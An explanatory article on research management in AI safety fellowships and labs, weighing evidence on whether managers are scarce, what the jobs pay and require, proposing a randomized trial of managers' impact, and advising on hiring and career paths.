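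The program should assign mentors, rather than individual fellows, to the two groups, because a mentor who reads a manager's notes on one fellow may start to treat their other fellows differently. To keep the groups similar, staff could pair mentors who work on similar subjects and have similar amounts of time, then toss a coin to decide which mentor in each pair joins which group. A fellow in the lighter group who gets into difficulty and needs a weekly manager should have one, but the analysis should still count them in the lighter group. Otherwise the fellows with the most problems would all end up in the other group.

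The main outcome should be the quality of the fellow's final write-up, which two researchers from outside the program could grade without knowing which group the fellow was in. MATS already grades research plans, but those grades would be a weaker measure because a better one might only reflect better formatting. One winter mentor said the manager helped with reports because the manager knew what structure the program expected.

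The program should also record:

- how many hours each mentor spends on each fellow, noted weekly;
- whether the fellow has published the work a year later, and whether they are still doing research;
- how the fellow answers MATS's existing survey questions.

The last item would help interpret every earlier survey. If fellows with weekly management say they got 14% more done but the outside graders see no difference between the groups, other programs will know to discount such answers. The follow-up after a year matters because of the finding about autonomy in doctoral training.

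The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose the standard deviation of fellows' output is 40% of the average, and the output of fellows who share a mentor has a correlation of 0.2. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual standards for a trial, one cohort of 60 could detect a gain of about a third in average output. Detecting Filan's 18% would take about 220 fellows, or four cohorts, and detecting 10% would take about 700. These figures depend on invented assumptions, but a small program clearly can't settle the question in one summer.

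If application scores predict half the variation in final output, adjusting for them roughly halves the number of participants a study needs. Several fellowships could also follow the same design and combine their results, so that each needs fewer participants, provided they agree on the grading beforehand. They should publish their analysis plan before the first fellow arrives, and publish the result even if the managers make little difference.

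Some fellows in the lighter group will feel that they got less than they were promised, so the program should explain the trial to applicants. The trial is easier to justify when there aren't enough managers for everyone, since some fellows would have to go without anyway. A program that is adding managers over two or three cohorts could run the trial during that time.

Companies and institutes rarely have 60 comparable researchers, but they can use the idea behind the Indian study. An employer that plans to give four teams a research manager over two years could draw lots for the order. If the team with the most problems goes first, it may well recover for other reasons and make the manager look better than they are. With only four teams the result would still be rough, and the employer would have to decide what to measure before the first manager starts.

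## Whether research managers are scarce, and why

People in AI safety often say that research managers are hard to find. They may mean that fellowships can't find enough of them, that the field has too few senior researchers with time to supervise juniors, or that AI companies and institutes can't find experienced managers for their research teams.

These shortages involve different people, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A former teacher who has read widely about AI safety might manage ten fellows at GovAI well, but couldn't tell a junior researcher when an experiment is badly designed. An excellent scientist could do that and still be bad at hiring for a team of twenty.

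### Research managers for fellowships

The most quoted claim about fellowship managers comes from Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. After speaking with him, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours wrote in a short newsletter post, *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), that research management "seems to be a substantial bottleneck". According to the post, this is because the job takes some familiarity with AI safety research as well as interpersonal skills and management experience, and because people who come to the field to have an impact generally want to do research themselves.

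That wording comes from 80,000 Hours. Kidd made a broader claim in an interview that Jacob Haimes published on his podcast *Into AI Safety* in February 2026. Kidd said the neglected opportunity in building the field was a type of person he calls an "amplifier", a category that includes research managers and several other jobs. He also called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, which is a claim about senior researchers.

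The claim has become firmer as others have repeated it. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* attributes to Kidd the claim that the field "is bottlenecked on research managers," without the earlier "seems." Neither post gives the number of unfilled jobs or qualified applicants.

Kidd is in a good position to know, since MATS employs research managers and he advises several other programs, including Pivotal. He also recruits for these jobs, and 80,000 Hours ends its post by sending readers to its job board, so both gain if more people apply. That is a reason to want figures, though an employer with plenty of good applicants would have little reason to say the job was hard to fill.

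### Senior researchers who can supervise

There is better evidence that senior researchers are scarce. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks, funding organizations and government bodies. MATS chose the organizations, most of which work on technical safety, and Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

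His main finding is that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, so an organization can have money for new staff and still be unable to take them on. Such organizations become extremely selective and hire people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers. They also rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, because a bad hire would use up supervision they can't spare.

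This finding is somewhat more believable because it is awkward for MATS, which trains the junior researchers these organizations can't absorb. But the report also describes fellowships as a good way for employers to observe candidates, and ends with an appeal for donations to MATS.

Teichman found a different problem at a few larger, well-established organizations, which clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't get permission for more posts. From outside, a team that can't hire because of its headcount limit may look just like one that can't find anyone.

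A shortage of supervisors is different from a shortage of research managers, but hiring research managers could partly relieve the first if they took over all of the supervisors' work except the science. Before an organization expects a manager to free up its senior researchers' time, it should find out how much of their meetings with juniors is about something other than the science.

### Amplifiers and managers for lab teams

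The word "amplifier" comes from an earlier MATS study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), in which yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 anonymous interviews with leaders and hiring managers (yams is a username). They sorted the people whom organizations wanted into three types:

- Connectors start new lines of research, often by bringing in ideas from other fields.
- Iterators test and develop ideas within an existing line of research.
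- Amplifiers help other researchers get more done, mostly by managing people and projects, and know enough of the science to follow it.

Kidd told Haimes that amplifiers have a role between operations staff and researchers. They can read a technical paper but don't spend their days working on models, and their success shows up in other people's work. He thinks the closest job in the technology industry is technical program manager.

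According to yams and colleagues, only technical safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff ranked amplifiers first. Smaller organizations most wanted iterators, followed by machine learning engineers. This makes sense, since a team of six can manage itself for a while but usually can't once it grows to 20. The safety teams at large AI companies also ranked iterators first, with amplifiers second.

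The study is now mostly useful as history. It predates the coding agents that have changed research work, and its findings are a consensus the team drew from interviews it couldn't attribute. Kidd gave Haimes the same ranking in 2026, saying that amplifiers were the "dominant hiring need" at organizations of 10 to 30 people and almost as much in demand as iterators at the larger companies. This may be a new observation, but it is so close to the 2024 results that it is probably based on them.

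Teichman's newer interviews support the weaker claim that demand for amplifiers is growing. He describes their work as facilitating research, managing projects that involve several organizations, and turning technical work into action, especially in governance. Much of this work isn't research management. When a reader asked whether the 2024 predictions had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't explicitly checked, though the three types still seemed sound.

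In the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host says iterators have historically been in the highest demand, but that this is starting to shift as organizations grow and AI agents make the engineering easier.

There is little public evidence of a shortage of managers for lab teams. The best is an April 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, quoted in a comment under the 2024 study. The team called managers its most important hire and wrote that management capacity was limiting its growth and that the role was hard to fill. No employer has published a comparable first-hand statement about hiring fellowship managers.

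This evidence is also two and a half years old, and by September 2026 Anthropic was only inviting expressions of interest in the job. The company may have hired enough managers, promoted researchers into the role, or decided to grow more slowly. One team's difficulty hiring in 2024 is a poor guide to what AI companies need now.

### Whether generalists are the larger gap

Another argument is that the shortage of research managers is part of a larger one. Kairos, which runs programs for people entering the field, and Constellation, a research center and shared office in Berkeley, argue that AI safety lacks competent generalists. These generalists include program managers, people managers, fieldbuilders (who recruit and train others for the field), founders and chiefs of staff.

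In their post, Kairos and Constellation write that more than 20 research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while about seven programs for other kinds of work will produce around 300. They estimate that organizations hire only 5 to 10 generalists a year from the routes designed for fieldbuilders. Someone with a talent for management therefore tends to enter the field through a research fellowship and become a researcher, whether or not research suits them.

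Their most useful figures are about applicants. A research job often attracts dozens of qualified people, while other jobs often attract zero to five, despite hundreds of applications. These figures come from their own hiring, anecdotes in their networks and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. Like most of the evidence on this subject, they come from people with something to offer, in this case the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 generalists that the same post announces.

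Kairos and Constellation claim only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and deliberately avoid saying that generalists have more impact. Their category is also very wide. It includes founders, for example, and a shortage of founders wouldn't make it harder for ERA to find someone to meet eight fellows a week. When several employers each count their qualified applicants, they may also be counting the same few people, or missing people who would have applied if they had known of the job.

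Low status probably discourages some people from becoming research managers. Kidd told Haimes that people have looked disappointed when MATS staff said they worked in operations, and he complained of a strong pull towards being a researcher. Yet MATS recently hired only 2 to 3% of applicants for its operations jobs, so stigma hadn't left it short of candidates there. Kidd separates operations from amplifier jobs, which take more technical knowledge, and he didn't give a hiring rate for research managers.

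### How many people could do the job

Whether research manager jobs attract enough good applicants depends on whom employers would accept. According to 80,000 Hours, project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all make excellent research managers. The research managers at MATS also want candidates to have research experience, which leaves far fewer people, because not many have done machine learning research and would rather help someone else do it.

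Kairos and Constellation write that experienced professionals can do finance, legal work and HR without knowing much about AI safety, but that program and talent management require a good understanding of the field and real commitment to its aims. Research management clearly belongs in the second group, so outsiders often don't qualify. But a candidate can acquire much of this understanding in a few months, so a program that trains people after hiring them can choose from many more candidates than one that expects them to arrive with it.

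*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to join the field. Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on the subject, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many such people there are. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing*, a post about training generalists, thinks organizations in the field can't define what they need, so they write the wrong job requirements and screen out the wrong candidates.

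Both sides of this disagreement could be right. An employer that asks for a published researcher with five years of management experience and deep knowledge of AI safety will find almost nobody. It may then conclude that research managers are scarce, when it has asked for someone who could get a better-paid job.

GovAI's advertisements suggest that some employers have already adjusted their hiring. In its September 2026 advertisement, GovAI prefers research experience but doesn't require it, and will consider promising applicants who aren't ready for the full job for a more junior post, Research Management Associate. This could mean that GovAI has struggled to find fully qualified candidates or, equally, that it likes to train its own. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an advertisement for a job supporting 8 to 14 fellows, is open to early-career researchers and operators.

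GovAI also reports nearly 20,000 fellowship applications a year for about 100 places. Far more people want to do research or policy work in the field than it has places for, and some of them might make good managers, but the figures don't show how many would take a management job.

### Repeated advertisements

The same few organizations repeatedly advertise for research managers. GovAI advertised for a *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)* to run the winter 2026 fellowship. It also advertised similar jobs in London, as *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, and in Washington, as *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, the second with about ten fellows per cohort. MATS has advertised in Berkeley and London, and one of its London advertisements was to stay open "until filled".

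An employer may advertise repeatedly because it can't fill a post or because it is growing. GovAI's job in Washington is an additional post in another city. GovAI says it is growing quickly and has the funding to continue, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) described itself as "scaling rapidly in 2026", with more fellowship cycles and larger cohorts. CBAI advertised a full-time and a part-time post in one round.

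Departures will also create vacancies. Daniel Filan, the MATS senior research manager who estimated a manager's impact, has since left for another job, according to Kidd. Avery Griffin has left too, and MATS's recruiting post quotes three other former employees. All of them liked working there. But a program that hires two managers a year to replace two who left has a retention problem that a wider search for candidates won't fix.

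At least one employer didn't seem worried about a lack of applicants. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent futures with enormous amounts of suffering, advertised for a research manager in summer 2026. It warned in its *Open Position* that it might close applications before the August deadline.

### What the jobs pay

If employers were competing for too few research managers, pay for the role should rise. The advertised pay figures are hard to compare because the jobs differ so much, and only GovAI's figure for its research manager comes from the employer's own page.

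| Post | Date | Advertised pay | Where the figure appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pivotal, research manager | 2024 | £42,000 | Second-hand |
| MATS, research manager, London | Undated | £30 to £45 an hour | Job-board copy |
| CBAI, research manager | 2026 | $100,000 to $145,000 | Second-hand |
| GovAI, research manager, London | September 2026 | £83,000 to £105,000 | Employer's page |
| GovAI, Research Fellow | August 2026 | $134,500 to $170,000 | Repost |
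| Center for AI Safety, research manager | Undated | $170,000 to $260,000 | Job-board copy |
| Anthropic, research manager | Undated | $340,000 to $425,000 | Second-hand |

The three second-hand figures are the least reliable. The hourly rate that MATS offered works out at about £62,000 to £94,000 a year, assuming 40 hours a week for 52 weeks.

GovAI's current pay range starts at about twice what Pivotal offered in 2024, but this isn't good evidence of rising pay, because GovAI may always have paid more. Showing a trend would require pay figures for the same post at the same employer in two different years.

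A comparison within GovAI is more informative. GovAI's *Research Fellow* advertises a post for someone who leads their own research and also supervises junior researchers. The Research Fellow earns roughly a fifth more than the fellowship manager, who would earn about $110,000 to $140,000 at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. Some of this gap could be because the Research Fellow may live in the United States, where salaries are higher. If GovAI found research managers harder to hire than researchers, it has not yet responded by paying them more.

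The Center for AI Safety job is for a senior researcher who also manages a team, so its pay is partly for research. Anthropic's manager would earn about three times as much as GovAI's. But Anthropic also pays its researchers very well, so the gap mostly reflects what AI companies pay and doesn't show that they find managers unusually scarce.

The pay gap could still affect nonprofits. A fellowship manager with a technical degree who gets good at managing researchers will notice what a company would pay for similar skills. If that person leaves after two years, the program has a shortage at the salary it can afford, although the field as a whole may not.

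Short contracts may discourage people as much as low pay. Some fellowships hire managers for about three months at a time, and *Research Manager, AI Governance* describes a part-time, fixed-term post that requires at least 80% of the working time in London during the fellowship. 80,000 Hours says the field lacks experienced managers, and one with a mortgage probably wouldn't be happy with these terms, though a student or a researcher between jobs might be.

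### Whether managers are scarce or mentors are

A shortage of fellowship managers is arguably only a side effect of other shortages. A fellowship needs money, mentors and fellows before it needs a manager. If funders paid for half as many places next year, demand for research managers would fall by about half, and people would stop calling them a bottleneck. The research manager post at CLR, for example, exists because Research Affiliates there have no line manager, so the research manager is their main source of regular support.

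The market for research managers is also small. If each of the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026 had a manager, and each manager supported 6 to 15 fellows at a time in two cohorts a year, the field would need about 70 to 210 full-time managers. The real number is probably lower, since some programs are part-time or have no such role. In a market that small, a shortage of fifteen managers would feel severe to the programs affected, but one good course could train enough people to fill the gap.

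MATS's managers reply that they relieve the shortage of mentors. Filan argues in the recruiting post that the field's rapid growth has made good mentorship a serious bottleneck, which research managers help to ease. If so, hiring a manager would let the same mentors take more fellows.

By a rough estimate from mentors' answers to MATS's winter 2023-24 survey, a research manager who works with two mentors frees 8 to 18 hours of mentor time over the program, while one more fellow would typically need about 20. Mentors who meet their fellows in groups could support more fellows in the same time, but the time saved isn't enough on its own for a program to grow much.

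A manager might still matter more by making mentors more willing to take part. A researcher at an AI company who can spare one hour a week may agree to supervise two fellows if someone else handles the planning and paperwork and helps the fellows through bad weeks. The best way to test this would be to ask mentors how many fellows they would take without a research manager.

Kidd's figures also cast some doubt on the argument that mentors are the real limit. MATS rejected about 80% of the 275 people who applied to mentor in one summer program. Kidd says that at least 100 of the mentors MATS has turned away were good enough, and that he passes their names to other programs. If each of those 100 took two or three fellows, MATS would have 200 to 300 more fellows and would need 33 to 50 more research managers at its usual ratio. So MATS, at least, seems to have more willing mentors than it can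 use, and its limit must be money, office space, staff or its own judgment about how fast to grow.

This doesn't contradict Teichman's interviews. Many senior researchers may be willing to advise a fellow for three months, but supervising a permanent junior colleague takes years, and the supervisor is responsible for the results.

### Data that would show a shortage

Most of the public evidence traces back to one organization. Kidd is the source for both 80,000 Hours and the contract post, co-wrote the 2024 study, and advised on the 2025 interviews. Kairos and Constellation spoke to their own set of leaders, so their post is the main independent support, but they asked about generalists.

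Employers already have much better information than this and could publish it without naming anyone. For fellowship managers, the most useful figures would be:

- how many applicants for each post reached a fixed standard (GovAI gives candidates a paid work test, so it could report how many passed);
- how long the post stayed open, and whether the employer advertised it again for the same start date;
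- how many people turned down an offer, and whether they objected to the pay, the location or the length of the contract;
- how many fellows or mentors the program turned away because it had no manager for them.

The last figure matters most. A program that had the money and mentors for 20 more fellows but rejected them because it was two managers short would clearly be bottlenecked by a lack of managers. If it instead had ten qualified applicants for each manager post but no money to hire them, it would be short of funding.

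The other two claims need their own figures. A shortage of supervisors would show up as funded junior posts that stay empty because nobody has time to supervise a new hire. For lab teams, the relevant figures are the number of vacant manager posts with approved budgets and the number of researchers reporting to each manager while those posts are vacant.

A program could also test some of the explanations itself. If it suspects that short contracts put people off, it could advertise its next post as a permanent job at the same annual salary, with the manager working on selection and alumni between cohorts. It could then compare the number of applicants who pass the work test with the number from the previous round.

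## Hiring research managers and becoming one

An employer hiring a research manager has to decide how much technical knowledge to require. A manager who knows too little may not notice that a fellow's plan can't work, but strict requirements leave few applicants.

### How much a manager needs to know

In the discussion of *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes put a broad understanding of the field ahead of deep technical knowledge. Some of his former MATS colleagues also want research experience, and they add in their recruiting post that research managers often have advanced degrees in subjects like computer science, physics or applied mathematics.

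The two positions are closer than they look. Holmes has a technical background himself, with a degree in aerospace engineering and ten years of work on technical products, and his colleagues can't expect a manager to be an expert on six fellows' topics at once. Neither side would want a manager who couldn't follow a machine learning paper. They are more likely to disagree about an applicant who can follow papers but has never done research. Holmes's account of his career mentions no research, so he seems to have been such an applicant, and MATS made him a senior research manager.

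The current MATS advertisement is closer to Holmes's view. MATS asks for two to five years of experience in any combination of project management, research management, people management, technical research, governance work and mentoring, so a project manager with four years' experience and no research background could qualify. A PhD is desirable but not required. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* advertisement from December 2025 has firmer requirements, with at least three years of management experience and two in a technical industry, but it doesn't require research experience either.

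ERA's 2023 fellows disagreed about how much their own manager's knowledge of the project mattered, but many thought it was important to have a manager they could ask about specific issues in their field, even one who wasn't responsible for their project. This suggests that a program with several managers can hire people with different strengths, such as one who knows interpretability, one who knows AI policy and one who is mainly good with people. ERA lists 16 research managers, seven of them on its AI program, and at least one of the seven also does technical safety research.

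Some ERA fellows also disliked how junior their managers were. ERA wasn't sure that more senior people would have wanted the job. In 2025 ERA asked applicants for a strong background in AI safety and governance, but also presented the job as a chance to test their fit for research management. Experienced managers don't need that chance, so ERA was probably still expecting fairly junior applicants who knew the field well.

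Anthropic's requirements are the most demanding. Its interpretability manager needs at least "2-5 years" of management experience, a record of leading highly technical teams, a background in machine learning or a related field, and the ability to contribute to complex technical discussions. But Anthropic lists familiarity with mechanistic interpretability, the team's subject, only as something strong candidates may have. It seems to trust a manager with good general technical judgment to learn the specialty on the job.

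| Post | Who judges the science | What the employer asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, research manager | Mentor | Two to five years of mixed experience |
| MATS, senior research manager | Mentor | Three years of managing, two in a technical industry |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, research manager | Mentors and fellows | Technical or governance research experience |
| ERA, research manager | Mentor, with a lot of influence from the manager | Strong AI safety background |
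| Anthropic, interpretability manager | Research lead, with the manager as partner | Record of leading highly technical teams, machine learning background |

Employers mostly ask for more knowledge when the manager has more say in the science. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative is an exception, because it wants research experience even though it doesn't let managers set research directions. That is reasonable if the managers coach fellows on debugging and experimental methods, as its advertisement says they do.

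A program that isn't sure whether its next manager needs to be a researcher could list the technical questions that fellows in its last cohort brought to their managers. If the mentor or someone else in the office could have answered nearly all of them within a day or two, the next manager doesn't need to be a researcher. If many went unanswered for weeks because the mentors were away, at least one manager needs to be a researcher.

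### What research on expert leaders can show

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher in London, has argued for years that organizations full of experts do better when experts lead them. Her studies cover universities, hospitals and workers in general.

The study closest to this question is Bäker and Goodall's *Feline Followers and “Umbrella Carriers”* (2020). They asked 615 British and Swedish academics how satisfied they were with their jobs and how good a researcher their head of department was. People who called their head "highly-distinguished" were about 0.7 standard deviations more satisfied than those who rated their head average or below, and were less likely to have thought about leaving.

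Cheerful people may rate both their job and their boss highly, so Bäker and Goodall also allowed for how satisfied each person was with life in general. The gap fell to just under 0.6. The head's research ability accounted for about 7% of the differences in job satisfaction between people. (The paper also reports a figure of up to 66%, but this is a share of the differences that its statistical model could explain, which were a small part of the total.)

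Bäker and Goodall suggest that strong researchers still think of themselves as academics after they become heads, and so act as "umbrella carriers" who protect their colleagues' research time from the university's administrators. They say that their data can't test this. If they are right, researchers benefit from the protection itself, which a research manager who has never published can still provide, for example by filling in a compliance form for a researcher.

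The study also doesn't show how department heads who can't do research but are very good at managing compare with other heads, which is an AI safety employer's main question. It compares distinguished researchers with everyone else, so it groups average researchers with people who do no research at all.

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used about 27,000 survey answers from young Americans in all kinds of jobs between 1979 and 1988. Moving from the lowest rating of a supervisor's competence to the highest corresponded to nearly one more point of job satisfaction on a four-point scale. The link was weaker but still held for people who stayed in the same job at the same workplace while their rating of their supervisor changed. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good employers have both competent bosses and happy staff.

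Their British data, from about 1,600 workers in 2000, are more interesting for research managers because they separate two kinds of competence. One question asked whether the supervisor could do the worker's job if the worker were away, and another asked whether supervisors knew their own job well. With both in the analysis, the difference between the lowest and highest answers was about 0.17 points on a seven-point scale for doing the worker's job and about 0.84 for the supervisor's own job. Both differences were statistically significant, but the one for knowing how to supervise was about five times as large.

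Artz and colleagues summarize their findings as showing that a boss's technical competence is important. For a research manager, whose job is separate from the researcher's, the British result suggests that being good at research management matters more than being able to step in and run the experiment. The result is a correlation from a general survey, and the supervisors in it probably included few research managers.

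These studies measure how people feel, but employers also care about the research itself. Bäker and Goodall mention older work on research performance. Andrews and Farris reported in 1967 that a line manager's technical ability predicted a scientist's creative performance better than managerial factors did, and Barnowe reproduced the result in 1975. Goodall and two colleagues found that economics departments whose heads had more citations went on to do better research.

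Goodall's best-known example, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), covers the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties. In cancer care, physicians ran 33 of the top 50 hospitals and 18 of the next 50. Goodall writes that this doesn't prove physicians lead better, since the best hospitals may prefer to appoint them. Running a hospital is also very different from being a research manager who meets six fellows a week.

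This research is a good reason to want a respected scientist in charge when one person manages both the science and the researchers' careers, but a much weaker one when the researchers already have a research lead or mentor to look up to as an expert. It is also compatible with the finding from sales firms that the best salespeople often aren't the best managers, since knowing the work can help a manager even if employers give it too much weight when choosing one.

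### How four people got the job

Holmes studied engineering at Bristol, couldn't find a job in Britain's small space industry, and went to work in financial technology in London. For ten years he was a technical product manager, building benchmarking and analytics platforms for capital markets. He joined MATS at the start of 2025. People with this background usually know how to plan work, keep it on schedule and talk to engineers about things they don't fully understand, so they mostly have to learn the field of AI safety.

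Daniel Filan was convinced as an undergraduate that AI could threaten human survival, and did a PhD in AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. He decided he didn't want a research career, but had enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work. At MATS he also helped run the selection of mentors, where it helps to know who does good research, and became a co-author on a fellow's paper. Someone who moves from research into this role has to learn to manage, and may be tempted to take over the interesting parts of a fellow's project.

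Jeffrey Heninger worked in plasma physics, trying to make fusion power possible, and taught physics to undergraduates for several years. He entered AI safety through AI Impacts, a research group, where he studied how past technologies developed and how people tried to influence them. He says a research manager's job is somewhere between that of a researcher and that of a teacher or tutor. Teaching is good practice for the one-to-ones, though a fellow's question often has no known answer that the manager can steer towards.

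In late 2021, Avery Griffin applied to AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams try out research. That led to a grant that let Griffin quit a job to do research full time, then to a place at MATS as a researcher, and finally to a job as a research manager there. Research managers who were once fellows know what it is like to be partway through a program, but they may assume that other fellows need the same things they did.

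All four had technical or research experience, and none of them mentions managing researchers before MATS. They all worked for one organization, and three of them wrote about the job in a post that invites applications. None came from executive coaching or human resources, and none tried the job and hated it. The cases show several ways into the role, but they can't show whether someone without a technical background would do well in it, as 80,000 Hours thinks some coaches and people managers would.

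### Trying the work part-time

Reading about research management won't tell people whether they like it. Another MATS manager, who dislikes doing research but loves coaching people, recommends several part-time ways to find out:

- **Mentoring for Algoverse**, whose participants write research papers for conferences. Mentors manage people and projects and comment on drafts without being technical experts, because other staff supervise the science. They get training, a detailed guide and weekly check-ins. The MATS manager thinks this is the best test.
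- **Teaching assistance at ML4Good**, which runs short AI safety courses, or at technical courses like ARENA. This is better practice for explaining ideas and giving career advice than for following a project.
- **Leading discussions for BlueDot**, which runs online courses about AI safety, or leading a project at AI Safety Camp.
- **Managing an intern** in an ordinary job, which doesn't require any contact with the field.

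This manager did most of these, but that is only one person's experience. The value of each depends on what someone is missing. A product manager who has run teams for years would learn little from managing an intern, but a lot from spending some evenings teaching people about the main risks from AI. A researcher with a PhD would probably learn more from managing the intern.

People trying out the work should also notice what they enjoy. If they come out of a call wanting to solve the participant's problem themselves, they may be happier as researchers. It is a better sign if they are still pleased a week later that the participant solved it. The same MATS manager thinks that people can learn project management and AI safety, but that the wish to help others seems innate. That might be too strong, since people often grow to like work they become good at. But taking the job in the hope that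 the wish will appear later would be a mistake.

Applying for a post early also makes sense. The MATS manager found that the application process there gives a good idea of the job, and received an offer about three months after an initial rejection.

### The case for a three-month contract

Some fellowships hire research managers for a single round, which gives a fuller test than volunteering. In May 2026, someone who had managed six research groups on the MARS program argued that such a contract could also be good for people who have done some safety research but haven't found a full-time job, assuming they return to research afterwards. The comparison was between managing five groups for three months and spending that time as a fellow in one group.

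| | Managing five groups | Being a fellow in one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | Setting priorities, dividing work, keeping up morale, publishing | Technical practice and deeper knowledge of one area |
| Line on a CV | Five teams managed, perhaps with several accepted papers | Perhaps a first-author paper at a top conference |
| Contacts | Five mentors and 15 to 20 fellows | One mentor, who might offer a job |
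| Main cost | No progress on one's own research | Experience of only one team |

The former MARS manager thinks a researcher without a first-author paper should probably get one before becoming a manager. For someone with several, another may add less than management experience, particularly if they want to lead a team or raise money to start one.

The former manager admits that the comparison isn't fair. It was meant to point out advantages that people overlook, so its case for being a fellow is short and partly a "strawman". It also leaves out internships and independent research.

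Some of the advantages also look smaller on inspection. A mentor who has worked with a research manager can vouch for their reliability and judgment but may not know whether they can design an experiment. An employer reading that a candidate "managed five teams with three accepted papers" can't tell whether the papers would have existed without the candidate. Knowing one mentor well may be more useful than knowing five slightly, since that mentor might have a job to fill.

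The drawbacks are more certain. A manager doesn't advance their own research, can lose momentum on unfinished projects, and may find it emotionally tiring to look after other people. The field may benefit if it's as short of research managers as some people claim, but the former MARS manager notes that the benefit depends on how easily someone else could fill each role.

Some evidence suggests that leading others doesn't have to end a research career. According to University Post's *Copenhagen heads of department are publishing like crazy*, 28 heads of department at the University of Copenhagen published an average of 7.5 works a year in the five years before their first appointment and 6.6 a year afterwards, a fall of 12%. Ten published more after their appointment than before. The newspaper also cites a German study in which deans published less if they took the post late in their careers,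 but not if they took it early.

This is only mildly reassuring for a contract manager. Claus Emmeche, a philosopher of science at Copenhagen, points out that department heads have no teaching duties, can delegate a lot, and appear on more papers as their networks grow. A researcher between jobs has no group that will keep producing papers. Goodall's advice is more useful. She says new heads who care about continuing their own research should negotiate for it when they discuss the role. A contract manager with a half-finished paper could ask for one day a week to work on it, and accept lower pay in return.

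When making the argument, the former MARS manager was working as a researcher on the PIBBSS fellowship and considering a full move to research management.

### What an application should test

Employers often learn about candidates from people they already trust. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative offers $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires. Referrals can reach people who aren't looking for a job, but they mostly reach people the field already knows. Someone like Holmes, who was more or less a product manager in a bank, is unlikely to hear about the post that way.

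Many of the qualities employers want are hard to see on a CV. MATS asks for empathy, strong listening skills and the capacity to "elicit and solve blockers". Nearly every applicant will claim these, and written answers have become less informative now that a chatbot can draft them. The application should therefore include some live exercises, such as those suggested below.

| What to test | Exercise | Good signs |
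| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out what's wrong | A 20-minute one-to-one with a colleague playing a fellow who has privately given up on the project | Asks about particular days, checks guesses aloud, doesn't rush to give advice |
| Questioning a plan | Half an hour to read a two-page project plan, then a discussion of it | Finds the assumption nobody has tested, and says what the mentor should decide |
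| Setting priorities | Six messages that arrive on the same morning, with two hours to deal with them | Answers the fellow who sounds unwell before the one whose draft is due on Friday |
| Writing for a mentor | A page of frank meeting notes to turn into five lines | Leaves out the private reason for a delay but not the delay |

The plan used in the exercise should be on a topic the candidate doesn't know, because managers deal with unfamiliar topics most weeks. The results can also help the employer judge whether the job requires technical knowledge. If candidates without research experience find the plan's weak point as often as candidates with it, the employer can stop requiring that experience, but if they never do, the employer has evidence for keeping the requirement.

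Whoever plays the fellow should use the same story with every candidate, and two people should each score every conversation before comparing notes. Otherwise the most charming candidate will probably get the job. The employer could also ask for a reference from someone the candidate has managed, taught or mentored, because a former boss will mostly know how the candidate behaved toward a manager.

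Candidates can use the same exercises to judge the employer. If no interviewer can say who decides when a mentor and a manager disagree, the new manager will probably have to find out during a dispute.

### Where the job leads

The next step at a large fellowship is to manage other research managers. MATS expected its senior managers to start with three or four, meet each one weekly, help with hiring and performance management, and report weekly to a director on fellows and projects at risk. They would also be responsible for their team's results, measured by feedback from fellows and mentors and by how many fellows complete the program's milestones.

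Each of these teams would support roughly 20 to 64 fellows, depending on how much help the fellows and mentors need. Three managers with 20 fellows have about seven each, while four managers with 64 have 16 each, or about 13 if the senior manager takes an equal share. Anyone considering the senior post should ask how many fellows the team will support, because managers with 16 fellows each will bring their boss many more problems than managers with seven.

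Promotion can come quickly. Holmes was a senior manager when he left after roughly a year, though his ten years in product management probably helped. The difference in pay between ordinary and senior managers can be small. MATS now offers ordinary research managers $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London, and senior ones up to $200,000 or £150,000. The top of the senior range in London has risen from £130,000 in December 2025, an increase of £20,000 in under a year, while the top in Berkeley hasn't changed. The London increase fits the claim that good managers are scarce, but a change in one post's pay is very little evidence.

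Some managers move to an institute, as Holmes did when he left MATS to do research management at AISI. The MATS manager who recommends part-time mentoring says that his role there is significantly different. AISI's advertisement for its alignment manager asked for a strong publication record, but Holmes mentions no papers, so either he has a different post or the requirement was more flexible than it sounded. People put off by one requirement in an advertisement should probably apply anyway, or at least ask about it.

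Moving to an AI company is harder. Anthropic wants experience evaluating performance and hiring for technical roles, which a fellowship manager mostly doesn't get because fellows aren't employees. A senior research manager gets some of this experience by managing other managers, but hasn't led a team of engineers. Anthropic offers about twice what MATS pays its senior managers, which is a strong incentive to try.

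A fellowship manager who wants to make this move could ask to take part in hiring rounds and help write reviews for the program's own technical staff. Engineering experience is harder to get this way. Someone who has never worked on a technical team might do better to spend a couple of years on one before applying.
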